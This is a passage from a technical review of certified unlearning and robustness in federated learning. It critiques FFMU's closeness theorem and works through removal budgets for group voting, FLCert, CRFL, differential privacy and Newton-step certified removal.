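The server averages the gradients before rounding, so by these equations the rounding on the devices does not affect the shared model. If all devices hold the same amount of data and take one step per round, the server applies PCMU's noise and rounding to the gradient of the pooled data.

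Unlike federated averaging, this average also gives every device the same weight. A device with ten pictures counts as much as one with 1,000, so each of its pictures has 100 times the influence on the shared model. Any removal budget counted in data points would have to allow for this.

FFMU changes the last step of PCMU as well. PCMU takes the most probable rounded value for each coordinate, but FFMU averages the predictions of all the models that the noise could produce:

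O(x) = E[f(x; Q(Ḡ + ε))].

Here x is an input, f is the prediction of a model trained with a given gradient, Q is the rounding, ε is the noise and E is the average over that noise.

An average over the noise, unlike the most probable value, usually changes a little whenever the gradient does, so FFMU loses the exact equality with retraining that PCMU was designed to certify. Each query also takes more computation, because the server has to approximate the average by running many noisy models. Che and colleagues don't say how many models they used.

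### From gradients to prediction functions

The "nonlinear functional theory" in the paper's title refers to the Nemytskii operator. For FFMU's purposes, this is a rule that takes a setting and returns a whole function. For example, it could take a number q and return the function h(x) = qx, so q = 2 gives a function that doubles its input and q = 3 gives one that triples it. In FFMU, the setting is the gradient that the server uses for an update, and the function is the resulting classifier, which gives a prediction for every possible picture. The weights before the update stay fixed, so the operator describes only one update.

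Che and colleagues want to limit how much the classifier changes when the gradient does. Without noise, a tiny change can have a large effect, because a coordinate just below a rounding threshold may jump from 0 to 1. With noise, the prediction is an average over a cloud of gradients. Moving the centre of the cloud a short distance leaves most of its weight where it was, so the average changes only slightly. For outputs between 0 and 1, moving the centre by a distance r changes the average by at most

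r / (√(2π) σ).

The averaged prediction is therefore a Lipschitz function of the gradient. With σ = 0.1, moving the gradient by 0.01 changes an output by at most 0.04. This bound holds for every image and every network, however many weights the network has.

### The bound between shared and local models

Theorem 4 of the FFMU paper uses this property to compare the shared model with the local ones. On every input, the shared model differs from each local model by at most

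(K − 1)Cd / (√(2π) Kσ).

K is the number of devices, C is the Lipschitz constant of the rounding step, and d is the largest distance between the gradients of any two devices. In the PCMU formulas, d is instead the number of input dimensions.

With K = 10, C = 1, d = 1 and σ = 0.1, the bound is 0.9/(2.507 × 0.1), or about 3.6. But the outputs lie between 0 and 1, so they can't differ by more than 1. Adding devices raises the bound towards 4.0. With many devices, guaranteeing a difference below 0.1 would require any two local gradients to be within about 0.025 of each other.

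Even users with similar data would probably not come that close. Suppose 100 devices each hold 600 randomly chosen images, the model has 100,000 weights, and the gradients of individual examples have a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate. Two devices' average gradients would then typically be about 1.8 apart by chance alone, which gives a bound of about 7.

Collecting more data on each device shrinks the differences between gradients that are due to chance, but not those that arise because users have different kinds of data. If one person photographs only shoes and another only coats, their gradients will stay far apart however many pictures they take. The bound is therefore weakest for users whose data differ most, and these users are also the ones who make federated learning difficult.

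More noise makes the bound smaller, which Che and colleagues present as a trade-off between closeness and accuracy. With enough noise, the models are close because none depends much on the data. By default, FFMU rounds any value within σ² of zero to 0. At σ = 10, this threshold is 100, or ten standard deviations of the noise, so practically every ordinary gradient rounds to 0 and no model learns anything.

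The constant C causes a separate problem, because rounding has no finite Lipschitz constant. At the default σ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.01, so 0.0099 rounds to 0 and 0.0101 rounds to 1. The inputs differ by 0.0002 and the outputs by 1, so C must be at least 5,000. Pairs closer to the threshold require larger values of C, without limit.

This mistake can be fixed. The proof adds the noise after rounding, but the algorithm adds it before, which smooths out the jumps. The Lipschitz limit therefore applies directly to the gradient, and C drops out of the formula. The proof also treats the gradient as three-dimensional, apparently because each coordinate can round to three values, but the corrected argument works in any number of dimensions. The corrected bound equals the published one with C = 1, so the 3.6 in the example still holds.

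### Closeness does not certify removal

Theorem 4 compares two models that were both trained on the full data, but a removal certificate has to compare the shared model with one retrained without the removed data. *Efficient Exact Unlearning for Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) explicitly excludes methods that only produce a model near the retrained one from its definition of exact federated unlearning.

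Suppose that 100 devices hold copies of the same 600 pictures, 60 of which show shoes. Then d is zero, so the bound is zero and the shared model equals every local model. Now all the users delete their shoe pictures. The bound is still zero because the users' data are still identical, but a retrained model couldn't learn to label shoes, while the original model may label them perfectly.

Che and colleagues claim that the closeness helps the shared model keep the local removal budgets "to a certain degree". They don't define this degree or give a budget for the shared model, in data points or users. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (2023) repeats the claim and doesn't derive a budget either.

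Local certificates can hold even when the shared model changes. For example, three devices might have gradients of 0.3, −0.1 and −0.1 for a single weight, which average to about 0.033. If the first user deletes some data and that device's gradient falls to 0.1, all three local signs stay the same, so every local certificate still holds. But the average becomes about −0.033, so the shared weight moves in the opposite direction.

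Theorem 4 does imply a weak removal guarantee for the first round. If a device's user deleted nothing, its local model is the same with or without deletions elsewhere, and both the original and the retrained shared model are within the bound of it. The two shared models are therefore within twice the bound of each other, provided that d also covers the gradients after the deletions. In the example with ten devices, this limits the difference between their outputs to 7.2, which is useless. The argument also doesn't use the local certificates.

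The server could preserve those certificates by averaging the local results after rounding. It would need to fix each device's weight in advance, because the usual weights N_k/N change when users delete examples. If every user's deletions stay within a valid local budget, every device sends the same message as before, and the server computes the same average. The same argument applies in each later round and doesn't require a Nemytskii operator.

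Che and colleagues argue instead that averaging the local models in the standard way makes a certificate difficult to guarantee. They describe one variant in their experiments, FFMU-N, as averaging the local PCMU models this way. But elsewhere they state that FFMU-N contains no randomized smoothing, so it is unclear what they tested.

Either way, the local budgets would probably be tiny. Reducing the batch size from 500 to FFMU's 50 lowers the worst-case budget in the earlier PCMU batch example from four deletions to zero.

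### A user budget for one round

A budget in users for a single round follows from a short calculation that is not in the FFMU paper. Suppose that K users have equal weight and m of them leave. If Ḡ_r is the average gradient of the remaining users and Ḡ_f that of the users who left, then

Ḡ_r − Ḡ = (m/K) (Ḡ_r − Ḡ_f).

No two users' gradients are more than d apart, so these two group averages can't be either. The overall average therefore moves by at most md/K.

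Suppose the server uses the most probable rounded value, as PCMU does. With FFMU's default noise and threshold, that value is simply the sign of the gradient. If r is now the smallest absolute value of any coordinate of Ḡ, every sign stays the same as long as

m < Kr/d.

With K = 100, d = 1 and r = 0.05, m must be below 5, so any four users can leave. This worst-case budget covers even the four most unusual users, however much data each has. It doesn't require a Lipschitz constant or an assumption about how the data are distributed, and the server can calculate r and d from the gradients it receives.

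The example is optimistic, though. In a model with 100,000 weights, a gradient whose coordinates are all at least 0.05 in size has a length of at least 15.8, so a distance of 1 between users would mean that they agree almost completely. Real gradients also have many coordinates close to zero. The certificate covers even one departure only if every coordinate exceeds 0.01 in size, and the smallest in the earlier PCMU illustration was about 0.0000001.

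The server can improve on this formula because it has each user's gradient separately. For each weight, it can sort and count users just as examples are sorted and counted in the centralised case. If 100 users have an average gradient of 0.05 and no user contributes more than 0.5, any nine users can leave without changing the sign. The server can't do this count under secure aggregation, which encrypts the users' messages and reveals only their sum.

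A majority vote would further limit the influence of extreme users. Each device would send only the signs of its gradient, and the server would take the more common sign for each weight. The result of a 70 to 30 vote would stay the same if any 39 users left, whatever the sizes of their gradients. The closest of 100,000 votes would still set the budget for the whole update, and that vote would often be nearly tied.

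K counts only the users who take part in the round, and many federated systems contact only a fraction of the devices each time. If ten of the 100 devices take part, K is 10, and with the same r and d the formula covers no departures. The retraining run would also have to contact the same users in each round, apart from those who left.

For the averaged predictions that FFMU actually uses, the same calculation gives an approximate guarantee. If m users leave, each output changes by at most

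md / (√(2π) Kσ).

With K = 100, d = 1 and σ = 0.1, this is 0.04 for one user and 0.16 for four. A top class that leads by more than 0.32 therefore stays on top after any four users leave. The indirect route through Theorem 4 would give a limit of 7.9, however many users leave. Che and colleagues' smoothing argument is therefore useful, but they applied it to the wrong pair of models.

### What happens over 200 rounds

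Both guarantees cover a single round, but FFMU runs for 200 rounds by default. As with PCMU, the sign budget for the full run is the smallest of the per-round budgets.

The approximate guarantee is harder to extend because the runs already differ slightly after the first round, and later training can make the difference grow. *SIFU* (2022) bounds this growth for ordinary federated training with and without one client. If the loss is smooth but not convex, each round can multiply an existing difference by up to

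(1 + ηβ)^s,

where η is the learning rate, β limits how fast the gradient changes with the weights, and s is the number of local steps per round.

With FFMU's learning rate of 0.1, 24 local steps and an illustrative β of 1, the bound on the original difference grows by a factor of about 9.8 per round, or more than eight billion over ten rounds. Real training runs probably diverge far less, but a certified budget can't rely on that. For smooth convex losses and suitable step sizes, gradient steps don't push the two runs apart, so the differences from each round add up rather than compound.

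When a client asks for removal in *SIFU*, the server uses the client's past contributions to find a saved model that the client had influenced very little. The remaining clients retrain from that model, so *SIFU* doesn't use its bound to leave the model unchanged.

### The experiments

Che and colleagues simulated 100 devices on one computer and used the same three datasets and network types as the PCMU experiments. The retraining times in the table include the original training.

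| Dataset | Data removed | FFMU accuracy | Retrained accuracy | FFMU time | Retraining time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 84.55% | 84.40% | 1,288 s | 1,847 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20% | 84.55% | 84.39% | 1,288 s | 2,538 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 54.84% | 53.66% | 986 s | 1,831 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 54.84% | 54.97% | 986 s | 3,318 s |
| SVHN | 10% | 90.71% | 90.93% | 1,826 s | 3,672 s |
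| SVHN | 20% | 90.71% | 90.12% | 1,826 s | 6,597 s |

FFMU's accuracy is close to that of retraining, but as with PCMU, removing the data hardly affects the retrained model. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model's accuracy ranged from 53.66% to 54.97% across five removal rates and was highest after the largest removal. Variation between runs could therefore explain the differences in the table. The paper again omits the accuracy of an ordinary model trained on all the data.

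Che and colleagues state that FFMU came closest to the retrained model's accuracy in every test. Their results contradict this for CIFAR-10 with 10% removed, where FedEraser was 0.82 points away and FFMU was 1.18. They also wrote their own versions of most competing methods because no public code was available, while they tuned FFMU over a range of settings.

The FFMU results pass one check that the PCMU results failed. On CIFAR-10, combining the errors on remembered and forgotten images gives an overall training error of 43.27% at four removal rates and 43.22% at the fifth, as one would expect if the same model had been used throughout.

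With 10% of CIFAR-10 removed, FFMU misclassified 47.68% of the forgotten images and 42.78% of the remembered ones. As with PCMU, this gap is too large to be due to chance. The removed images may have been harder than average, or the model may not have trained on them. Che and colleagues don't explain how they chose the images to remove.

The FFMU paper doesn't describe how it divides the images among the 100 devices. A random division would make the users very similar, which is the easiest case for the theorem. The paper reports no values of d, no local budgets and no test in which a whole user leaves, so its experiments provide no evidence about a budget counted in users. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* classifies FFMU as a method for removing part of a client's data.

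The reported retraining time rises steeply with the share of data removed, although retraining should be faster when less data remains. On CIFAR-10, one ordinary training run takes about 167 seconds, and retraining after removals of 5%, 8%, 10%, 15% and 20% takes about 5, 8, 10, 14 and 19 times as long. The experiment apparently retrained the model once for every 1% of data removed, which fits the paper's remark that other methods handle requests one by one.

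If a server collected the requests and retrained once, training and retraining on CIFAR-10 would take about 330 seconds, compared with 986 seconds for FFMU. FFMU's training takes five to six times as long as ordinary training, so it saves time only after about five separate retrainings, and only if the unchanged model is a valid substitute for a retrained one. On Fashion-MNIST with 5% removed, even repeated retraining was faster overall than FFMU, taking 1,113 seconds compared with 1,288.

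These times come from a simulation without network delays or absent users. In a real system, retraining would take much longer than the computation alone, so a valid federated budget could save more time than it would in the simulation.

### Exact methods without a fixed budget

No later work seems to derive a budget for the shared model from FFMU's theorem. Other researchers have matched retraining without guaranteeing a number of removals in advance.

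*Exact-Fun*, by Xiong, Li and colleagues, presents the method closest to FFMU and also uses rounding to keep the model stable. When a user requests a deletion, that user's device computes a new model from the remaining data. If the new model rounds to the same values as the old one, the shared model stays unchanged; otherwise, the users retrain. The method needs no assumption about which examples people will delete, because it checks the actual request. But nobody knows beforehand how many requests will pass the check, and each one requires some computation on a device.

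Quan, Wu and Montana (2026), in *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models*, point out that such methods still trigger retraining occasionally, which is burdensome in a federated system. They avoid this by training only a small final layer on top of a large, fixed model. The fixed model turns each example into a list of features, and the final layer learns to predict labels from those features by ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large weights.

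The best weights for this layer depend on the data only through two sums, one of the products of every pair of features and one of the products of features and labels. To delete some examples, a device computes their share of both sums and sends it to the server, which subtracts it and solves for the new weights. These weights equal those from retraining for any number of deleted examples or users, including worst-case removals, and computing them requires only one round of communication. In experiments on four datasets, the weights matched those from retraining to within about one part in a billion.

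Quan and colleagues also prove that the average features alone are not enough for exact deletion, a limitation similar to that of the average example in PCMU's first version. Their guarantee covers only the final layer, so if the large model learned from the deleted data, the data's influence on that model remains.

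## Certified limits on the number of malicious or removed users

FFMU's theorem gives no limit on how many users can leave. Two earlier federated defences, both designed to stop attackers, deal with users more directly. A malicious user is more dangerous than a bad training example because the user controls a whole device and can send the server any update. Voting over groups of users can certify predictions against such attackers, and a small change to the argument also gives a budget for users who leave. CRFL, which adds noise to a single shared model, protects against a narrower attack, and its certificate doesn't cover a user who withdraws completely.

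### Voting over random groups of users

Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, apply the idea of bagging to users instead of examples. The server does the following:

1. Draw k of the n users at random, without replacement.
2. Train a shared model with only these users, by federated averaging or any other method.
3. Repeat until there are N models.
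4. Classify each test input with all N models and choose the label with the most votes.

A random group avoids m given users with probability

q = C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If m users become malicious, they can influence only the share 1 − q of groups that contain at least one of them. In the worst case, every affected model had voted for the winner and now votes for the runner-up. The winner loses 1 − q of the vote and the runner-up gains the same amount, so the prediction is safe if

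p_A − p_B > 2(1 − q).

The certified limit holds even if the malicious users invent data, coordinate with each other and send arbitrary updates. Cao and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a higher limit from the same two vote shares without making assumptions about the training method.

In the main experiment, the 60,000 MNIST training images were spread over 1,000 simulated users, and 500 models were each trained on the data of ten users. Certified accuracy was 88% with 20 malicious users and fell to zero with 61. A single model trained on all users' data was more accurate with no malicious users, but one malicious user could reduce its certified accuracy to zero, because federated averaging lets a single user send an update large enough to control the result.

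Certified accuracy drops to zero at 61 malicious users because of the number of models, and this has little to do with MNIST. Even when all 500 models agree on an image, the confidence bound gives p_A = 0.968, because it must hold for all 10,000 test images at once. The lead is then at most 0.937, which is enough to certify against 60 malicious users but not 61. The same calculation gives a maximum of 42 users with 100 models and 63 with 1,000. This helps explain why certified accuracy rose a lot between 100 and 500 models but very little between 500 and 1,000.

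Cao and colleagues also used motion data from the smartphones of 30 people, training each model on data from two of them. There are only 435 possible pairs, so they trained a model for every pair and got a certificate with zero probability of failure. Certified accuracy reached zero at nine malicious users, when more than half of the pairs contain at least one of them.

### Why removal is easier than attack

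Cao and colleagues don't consider users who leave, but the deletion argument of Jia and colleagues for bagging also works for users. If m users leave, the groups that contained them disappear, whereas groups with a malicious user stay and can switch sides. The winner therefore loses at most 1 − q of the original vote and the runner-up gains nothing, so the prediction is safe if

p_A − p_B > 1 − q.

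The same number of malicious users would require twice this lead. The table applies both conditions to 1,000 users in groups of ten, with leads in percentage points.

| Users affected | Groups with at least one of them | Lead needed if they are malicious | Lead needed if they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 18.4% | 36.7 | 18.4 |
| 60 | 46.3% | 92.6 | 46.3 |
| 100 | 65.3% | impossible | 65.3 |
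| 239 | 93.6% | impossible | 93.6 |

Any prediction certified against 20 malicious users has a lead above 36.7 points, so it stays the same if any 44 users leave. In the MNIST experiment, certified accuracy against 44 departures was therefore also at least 88%. If all 500 models agree on an image, any 239 of the 1,000 users can leave without changing the prediction. As with bagging, a cautious server operator would stay well below the limit.

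The smartphone data is a more extreme example. If all 435 pairs agree, any 28 of the 30 people can leave without changing the prediction, because the remaining two were already one of the pairs and their model voted for the same label. The same unanimous vote tolerates only eight malicious users.

These budgets cover worst-case removal, and a user with 10,000 photographs counts the same as a user with ten. But data that only a few users hold has little effect on the vote. If 20 of the 1,000 users hold all the examples of some class, 81.6% of the groups contain none of those users, so the ensemble will almost never predict that class. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable with any method, because a prediction that stays the same when any 20 users are removed can't depend on data that only 20 users hold.

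### Fixed groups

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds a version of the method in which each user belongs to exactly one group. The server assigns users to groups by hashing their user IDs, much as Levine and Feizi assign training examples to partitions. As with those partitions, each malicious user can reduce the lead by at most two votes.

On MNIST, with 500 groups and 100 malicious users out of 1,000, certified accuracy was 81% when the training examples were evenly distributed. It was at most 74% in a test where the users' data differed more.

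As with partitions, removal is no easier to certify here than an attack, because a group that loses a user still votes after retraining. Random groups avoid this because they always have k members, so retraining can't produce a group that had no vote before.

The server could instead discard the whole group when a member leaves. Each departure would then remove at most one vote, so the same lead would withstand about twice as many departures. But the ensemble would also lose the data of the group's other members, and the retrained ensemble used for comparison would have to follow the same rule.

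Small groups also weaken the privacy that federated learning is supposed to provide. With 1,000 users in 500 groups, the average group has two members. In a group of two, each user can work out the other's update by subtracting their own from the change in the shared model.

A certificate protects only predictions with a large enough lead in the vote. *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025) reports that its attack severely damaged FLCert on CIFAR-10 when 10% or 20% of the users were malicious. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the certificates cover a limited number of malicious users. In FLCert's original CIFAR-10 experiments, for example, the 100 users form only 20 groups, so even a unanimous prediction is certified against at most ten malicious users.

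### CRFL: noise on the shared model

*CRFL* (Certifiably Robust Federated Learning; Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) keeps a single shared model and defends against backdoor attacks. In these attacks, malicious users add a small pattern to some of their training images and give those images a false label, so the trained model later assigns that label to any image with the pattern.

In each round, the server averages the users' updates as usual. If the norm of the resulting weights exceeds a limit ρ, the server scales them down so that their norm equals ρ. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and sends the result to the users. After the last round, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and answers each query by majority vote among them. Because the copies all come from one trained model, training takes about as much computation as ordinary federated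 training, but each query must be run through all 1,000 copies.

The certificate covers R malicious users who attack together in one round and behave honestly in all the others. During the attack, each of them changes some training examples by a distance of at most ‖δ‖ and multiplies the resulting update by a factor γ to increase its influence. If the attackers are alike, they can move the shared model by at most

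D = 2R p γ τ η b L ‖δ‖.

p is each attacker's weight in the average, τ is the number of local training steps, η is the learning rate, and b is the fraction of each batch that is altered. L is an upper bound on how fast the gradient changes when an example changes.

The server's noise then turns this distance into a partial overlap between two clouds of possible models, one with the attack and one without. Their Kullback-Leibler divergence is at most D²/(2σ²). In later rounds, both versions go through the same honest training. Applying the same process to two probability distributions can't make them easier to tell apart, so the divergence can't grow. Clipping and noise also multiply it by at most 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1 in every round. At the end, the predicted label is safe if the remaining divergence is at most

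−log(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²).

The noise helps here because a small difference between two ordinary training runs can grow from round to round, as it does in the *SIFU* bound.

Xie and colleagues present their results as curves, but we can calculate an example from their MNIST settings. There are 20 users. Each attacker alters 5% of every batch, changes each altered image by 0.1, takes 30 steps with a learning rate of 0.001, and multiplies the update by ten. With σ = 0.01 and a vote of 70% against 10%, D must stay below 0.0079. The certificate then covers 12 malicious users out of 20, according to the published formulas.

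That number depends heavily on L. For logistic regression, the one-layer model used in all the CRFL experiments, Xie and colleagues derive L = √(2 + 2ρ + ρ²), or about 4.1 in this example. Their proof assumes that each input has a length of at most 1. They scale each pixel to between 0 and 1, but an image with 784 such pixels can have a length of up to 28. For an input length of 9, for example, the same derivation gives L = 28, and the certificate covers only one malicious user.

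The proof also requires a smooth, convex loss, which excludes ordinary neural networks. Xie and colleagues describe how to calculate L efficiently for general networks as an open question.

### What the later rounds contribute

In theory, honest training after the attack should make the certificate stronger, because each round reduces the divergence. In the experiments, more rounds didn't increase the largest change the server could certify. Xie and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems in computing Φ, but exact arithmetic wouldn't help. The ratio ρ/σ is at least 200 in all the default settings, so the reduction factor differs from 1 by less than 10⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, and no realistic number of rounds could have a visible effect.

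A ratio of 2 would reduce the divergence by about 5% per round. But the MNIST model has 7,840 weights, so the noise vector would be about 44 times as long as the weight vector and would erase almost everything the model had learned.

The last step of the proof also has a gap. The divergence bound compares all the models that training could produce when every round draws fresh noise, but the server trains only once and makes its 1,000 copies by varying just the final noise. The vote among these copies may differ from the vote over all possible training runs.

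A simple repair, which the paper doesn't use, works for convex losses. If the runs with and without the attack use the same noise and batches, and the learning rate is small enough, then honest training steps, averaging and clipping can't move the two models further apart. D therefore also limits the distance between the final models, and the smoothing theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies directly to the weights. In the MNIST example, the theorem allows a distance of 0.0090, slightly more than the 0.0079 from the original argument.

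### Complete withdrawal does not fit CRFL

CRFL's proof compares an attacked run with one in which the same users stay, send updates from clean data, and multiply those updates by the same factor γ. A certificate against 12 malicious users therefore covers altered examples but not the removal of even one user.

The attack in the proof lasts one round, so it resembles a user who contributes bad data once. Removing a user has a different effect because their whole update disappears, which gives the other users more weight in the average, and because this happens in every round in which they would have taken part.

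We can adapt the repaired argument to work out how many rounds the noise would cover. If the inputs have length at most 1, a user's 30 local steps move the model by at most 0.042. Removing one of 20 equally weighted users changes the average by at most 0.0042 per round, and these changes can add up. The allowed distance of 0.0090 therefore covers two rounds. With 1,000 users it would cover 106 rounds, but still only the removal of one user. These are worst-case bounds, and removing a user would have much less effect if the users had similar data.

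The calculation needs a limit on the size of each user's update, but CRFL limits only the length of the whole model's parameter vector. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) limits each update and uses user-level differential privacy to derive certificates against a given number of malicious users.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues report zero certified accuracy for CRFL with one malicious user. This result follows from their wider definition of an attack, which lets the user change local data without limit. They did not run an attack to obtain it. CRFL's own certificate for small changes in the data can still hold.

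### Costs and trust

Voting over random groups multiplies the users' work. In the MNIST experiment with groups of ten, each user belonged to five of the 500 groups on average. Each group's model trained for 3,000 rounds, so users took part in an average of 15,000 rounds, compared with 3,000 for a single model.

Fixed groups need less work because each user trains only one model, and small groups also finish training sooner. Cao and colleagues matched the workload of an ordinary system that trains for 1,000 rounds and contacts 10% of its users each round. With 100 rounds per group, FLCert reached a certified accuracy of 73% against 100 malicious users, close to its maximum of 74%. The server must still store 500 models and run all of them for each query.

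CRFL avoids training hundreds of models, but the noise it adds can reduce accuracy. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested it against the F3BA backdoor attack. The noise that stopped the attack in most rounds also reduced the model's main-task accuracy by nearly half compared with ordinary federated averaging.

Unlike the voting budget, CRFL's certificate depends on how much data each user has. An attacker with ten times the weight in the average can move the model ten times as far, so the certificate covers only a tenth of the change in each example. Differences in the kind of data users have affect voting too, because they make the individual models less accurate. When most of each user's images showed the same digit, the ensemble of random groups still had a certified accuracy of 83% with ten malicious users.

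A server also has to decide what counts as a user. Someone who registers a phone, a tablet and a laptop as separate users takes up three removals in the budget when they leave. An attacker can likewise exceed the limit on malicious users by creating many fake accounts.

Some recent certified methods act only after a deletion request, so they don't replace a removal budget. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) describes CFRU, which rolls back a departing user's past updates in recommendation systems. *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) covers training without a central server. Its method adds noise that depends on how much data users delete, and its proof assumes that all users hold the same amount of data and ask to delete the same number of examples.

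Both voting and CRFL require users to trust the server, because users can't easily check that it drew the groups at random or added the promised noise. *EFU* (2025) points out that existing federated unlearning methods also depend on the server to carry out each request. EFU uses encryption so that the server can't leave out a user's unlearning update.

That protection doesn't help with a removal budget, because there is no unlearning update to enforce. A server with a valid budget leaves the model unchanged after a request, just as a server that ignores the request would. To tell them apart, an auditor would need the server's records of the groups, the votes and all earlier departures.

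## Removal limits from noise added during training or unlearning

The voting certificates guarantee that a label won't change, and PCMU is meant to guarantee that no weight will. Another kind of certificate allows the model to change. The developer adds random noise during training or after a deletion request, then proves that the resulting model comes from nearly the same probability distribution as one trained without the deleted data. Someone who inspects the model therefore can't tell with much confidence whether the data was ever used to train it.

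### A guarantee about probabilities

The definition compares two procedures. One trains on all the data and then handles a deletion request. The other trains only on the remaining data and handles an empty request. In the version that Huang and Canonne use, the unlearning is (ε, δ) if, for every set W of possible models,

P(the first procedure gives a model in W) ≤ e^ε P(the second gives a model in W) + δ,

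and the same holds with the two procedures swapped.

If ε = 1 and δ = 0, an outcome with a 1% chance under one procedure has at most a 2.7% chance under the other. An observer who initially thinks the two procedures are equally likely can become at most 73% sure which one produced the model. At ε = 0.1 the limit is 52.5%, and at ε = 10 it is 99.995%, so the guarantee gives almost no protection at ε = 10. δ allows for rare outcomes that break the bound, so it has to be very small.

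Weights close to those of the retrained model can still reveal that a removed example was in the training data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a linear model in which each weight depends on a single training example. If that example was never in the data, its weight is exactly zero. A removal method might leave it at 0.001 instead, and anyone who saw that value would know the example had been there. Adding noise solves this problem because the retrained model's weight would then also be slightly off zero.

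### Private training gives a budget in advance

Differential privacy applies the same inequality to training. An algorithm is (ε₀, δ₀)-differentially private if changing one training point keeps its distribution over models within the bound set by ε₀ and δ₀. To cover removals, the definition must count leaving a point out as a change, but some versions only count replacing it with another.

With such an algorithm, the developer trains once and does nothing when someone asks for deletion. Removing k points is equivalent to k single removals in sequence. If δ₀ = 0, each removal multiplies the probabilities by at most e^ε₀, so the total ε for k removals is at most kε₀. With ε₀ = 0.1 and a target of ε = 1, the budget covers any ten points, including the most unusual ones.

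If δ₀ is above zero, later links also multiply the δ from earlier ones. The total is

δ = δ₀ (e^(kε₀) − 1) / (e^ε₀ − 1).

The table uses ε₀ = 0.1 and δ₀ = 0.000001.

| Points removed | ε | δ | Highest certainty for an observer, ignoring δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.000016 | 73.1% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.0014 | 99.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.21 | 99.995% |

After 100 removals, δ alone would allow a 21% chance of an outcome that reveals the deleted data. Much of this growth comes from the crude accounting. For Gaussian noise, Huang and Canonne use another measure of privacy loss, ρ, which grows with the square of the number of points removed. If ρ is 0.0002 for one point, the standard conversion gives ε = 0.096 for one removal and 0.98 for ten, with δ fixed at 0.00001.

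In the user-level version, each step in the chain removes everything one user contributed, so the budget is measured in users. The noise must therefore be large enough to hide the largest contribution the system accepts from any user.

User-level privacy also protects individual predictions. Suppose private training produces a model that predicts the winning class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. If k users leave, p_A falls by at most a factor of e^(kε₀) and p_B rises by at most the same factor. With δ₀ = 0, the most probable prediction therefore stays the same as long as

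k < ln(p_A/p_B) / (2ε₀).

If the probabilities are 90% and 5%, and ε₀ = 0.1, any 14 users can leave. The same formula covers 14 malicious users if the privacy guarantee allows users to change their data arbitrarily. The probabilities are defined over training runs, so the developer can't estimate them from one trained model, and CRFL's proof has the same problem.

A smaller ε₀ raises this limit only if the votes stay the same, and the extra noise tends to bring them closer together. Xie and colleagues found that, in private federated learning, more privacy gave stronger certified limits on the damage an attack could do, but not always stronger certificates for predictions.

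### Certified removal with a Newton step

In private training, the noise has to hide every possible removal because no one knows yet which points will be removed. Guo and colleagues correct the model after a removal request arrives, so the noise has to hide only the error in that correction. They call this guarantee certified removal.

Their method applies to linear models with a convex loss, such as logistic regression. When someone deletes a point, the developer computes Δ, that point's contribution to the gradient, and H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data. The new weights are

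w⁻ = w + H⁻¹Δ.

This is one step of Newton's method, which approximates the loss by a quadratic function and jumps to its minimum. For least squares the loss is exactly quadratic, so the step reproduces retraining and needs no noise, as in the ridge-regression method of Quan and colleagues. For logistic regression a small error remains. At the true minimum the gradient of the remaining loss would be zero, and its actual length after the step is at most

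1 / (λ²(n − 1)),

where n is the number of examples, λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, and each input has a length of at most 1.

The direction of this leftover gradient could still reveal the deleted point. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random linear term b·w to the loss before training. A model with a small leftover gradient exactly minimises the loss for a slightly different b, so an observer who doesn't know b can't easily tell it from a model retrained without the deleted point.

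The bound on the leftover gradient grows in proportion to the number of removals, so a given amount of noise covers a limited number of them. With n = 60,000, λ = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, each removal adds at most 0.167 to the leftover gradient. If each coordinate of b has a standard deviation of 10, the noise can mask a total of 2.05, or 12 removals. After that, the developer has to retrain with fresh noise. With ten times as much data, the developer could also use ten times as much noise, because the penalty term grows with n and so the weights would shift by about the same amount. The budget would then be 1,228 removals.

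Guo and colleagues also derive a bound from the actual data, which is much tighter in practice. But unlike with private training, the developer has to carry out every update. Solving for H⁻¹Δ takes on the order of d³ operations for d weights, or about 10⁹ for 1,000 weights and 10¹⁵ for 100,000.

Stopping training early creates another error. On depth images from the NYU-Depth collection, *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* measured a leftover gradient after the Newton step even with long training, so it had to add noise to get a valid guarantee.

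### How many deletions accuracy can withstand

Enough noise can certify any number of removals, but it makes the model useless. Sekhari and others introduced deletion capacity in 2021. It is the largest number of points a method can unlearn, at a given ε and δ, while the expected loss on new data stays within α of the best possible.

Huang and Canonne prove how this capacity scales if the developer stores nothing except the model, as with private training. For strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with a minimum amount of curvature everywhere), it is proportional to

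nε√α / √(d log(1/δ)).

Doubling the dataset doubles the capacity, and using 10,000 times as many weights divides it by 100. In general, no method that stores only the model can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

Storing more information can reduce the loss of capacity in larger models. The method of Sekhari and others keeps second derivatives for a Newton step, and its capacity falls only with the fourth root of the number of weights, d, so a model with 10,000 times as many weights has a tenth of the capacity. However, according to *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, the method needs memory proportional to d², which is ten billion numbers for 100,000 weights. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) cites the gap between the two capacities as a reason to design methods that use the deleted points themselves rather than rely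 on private training.

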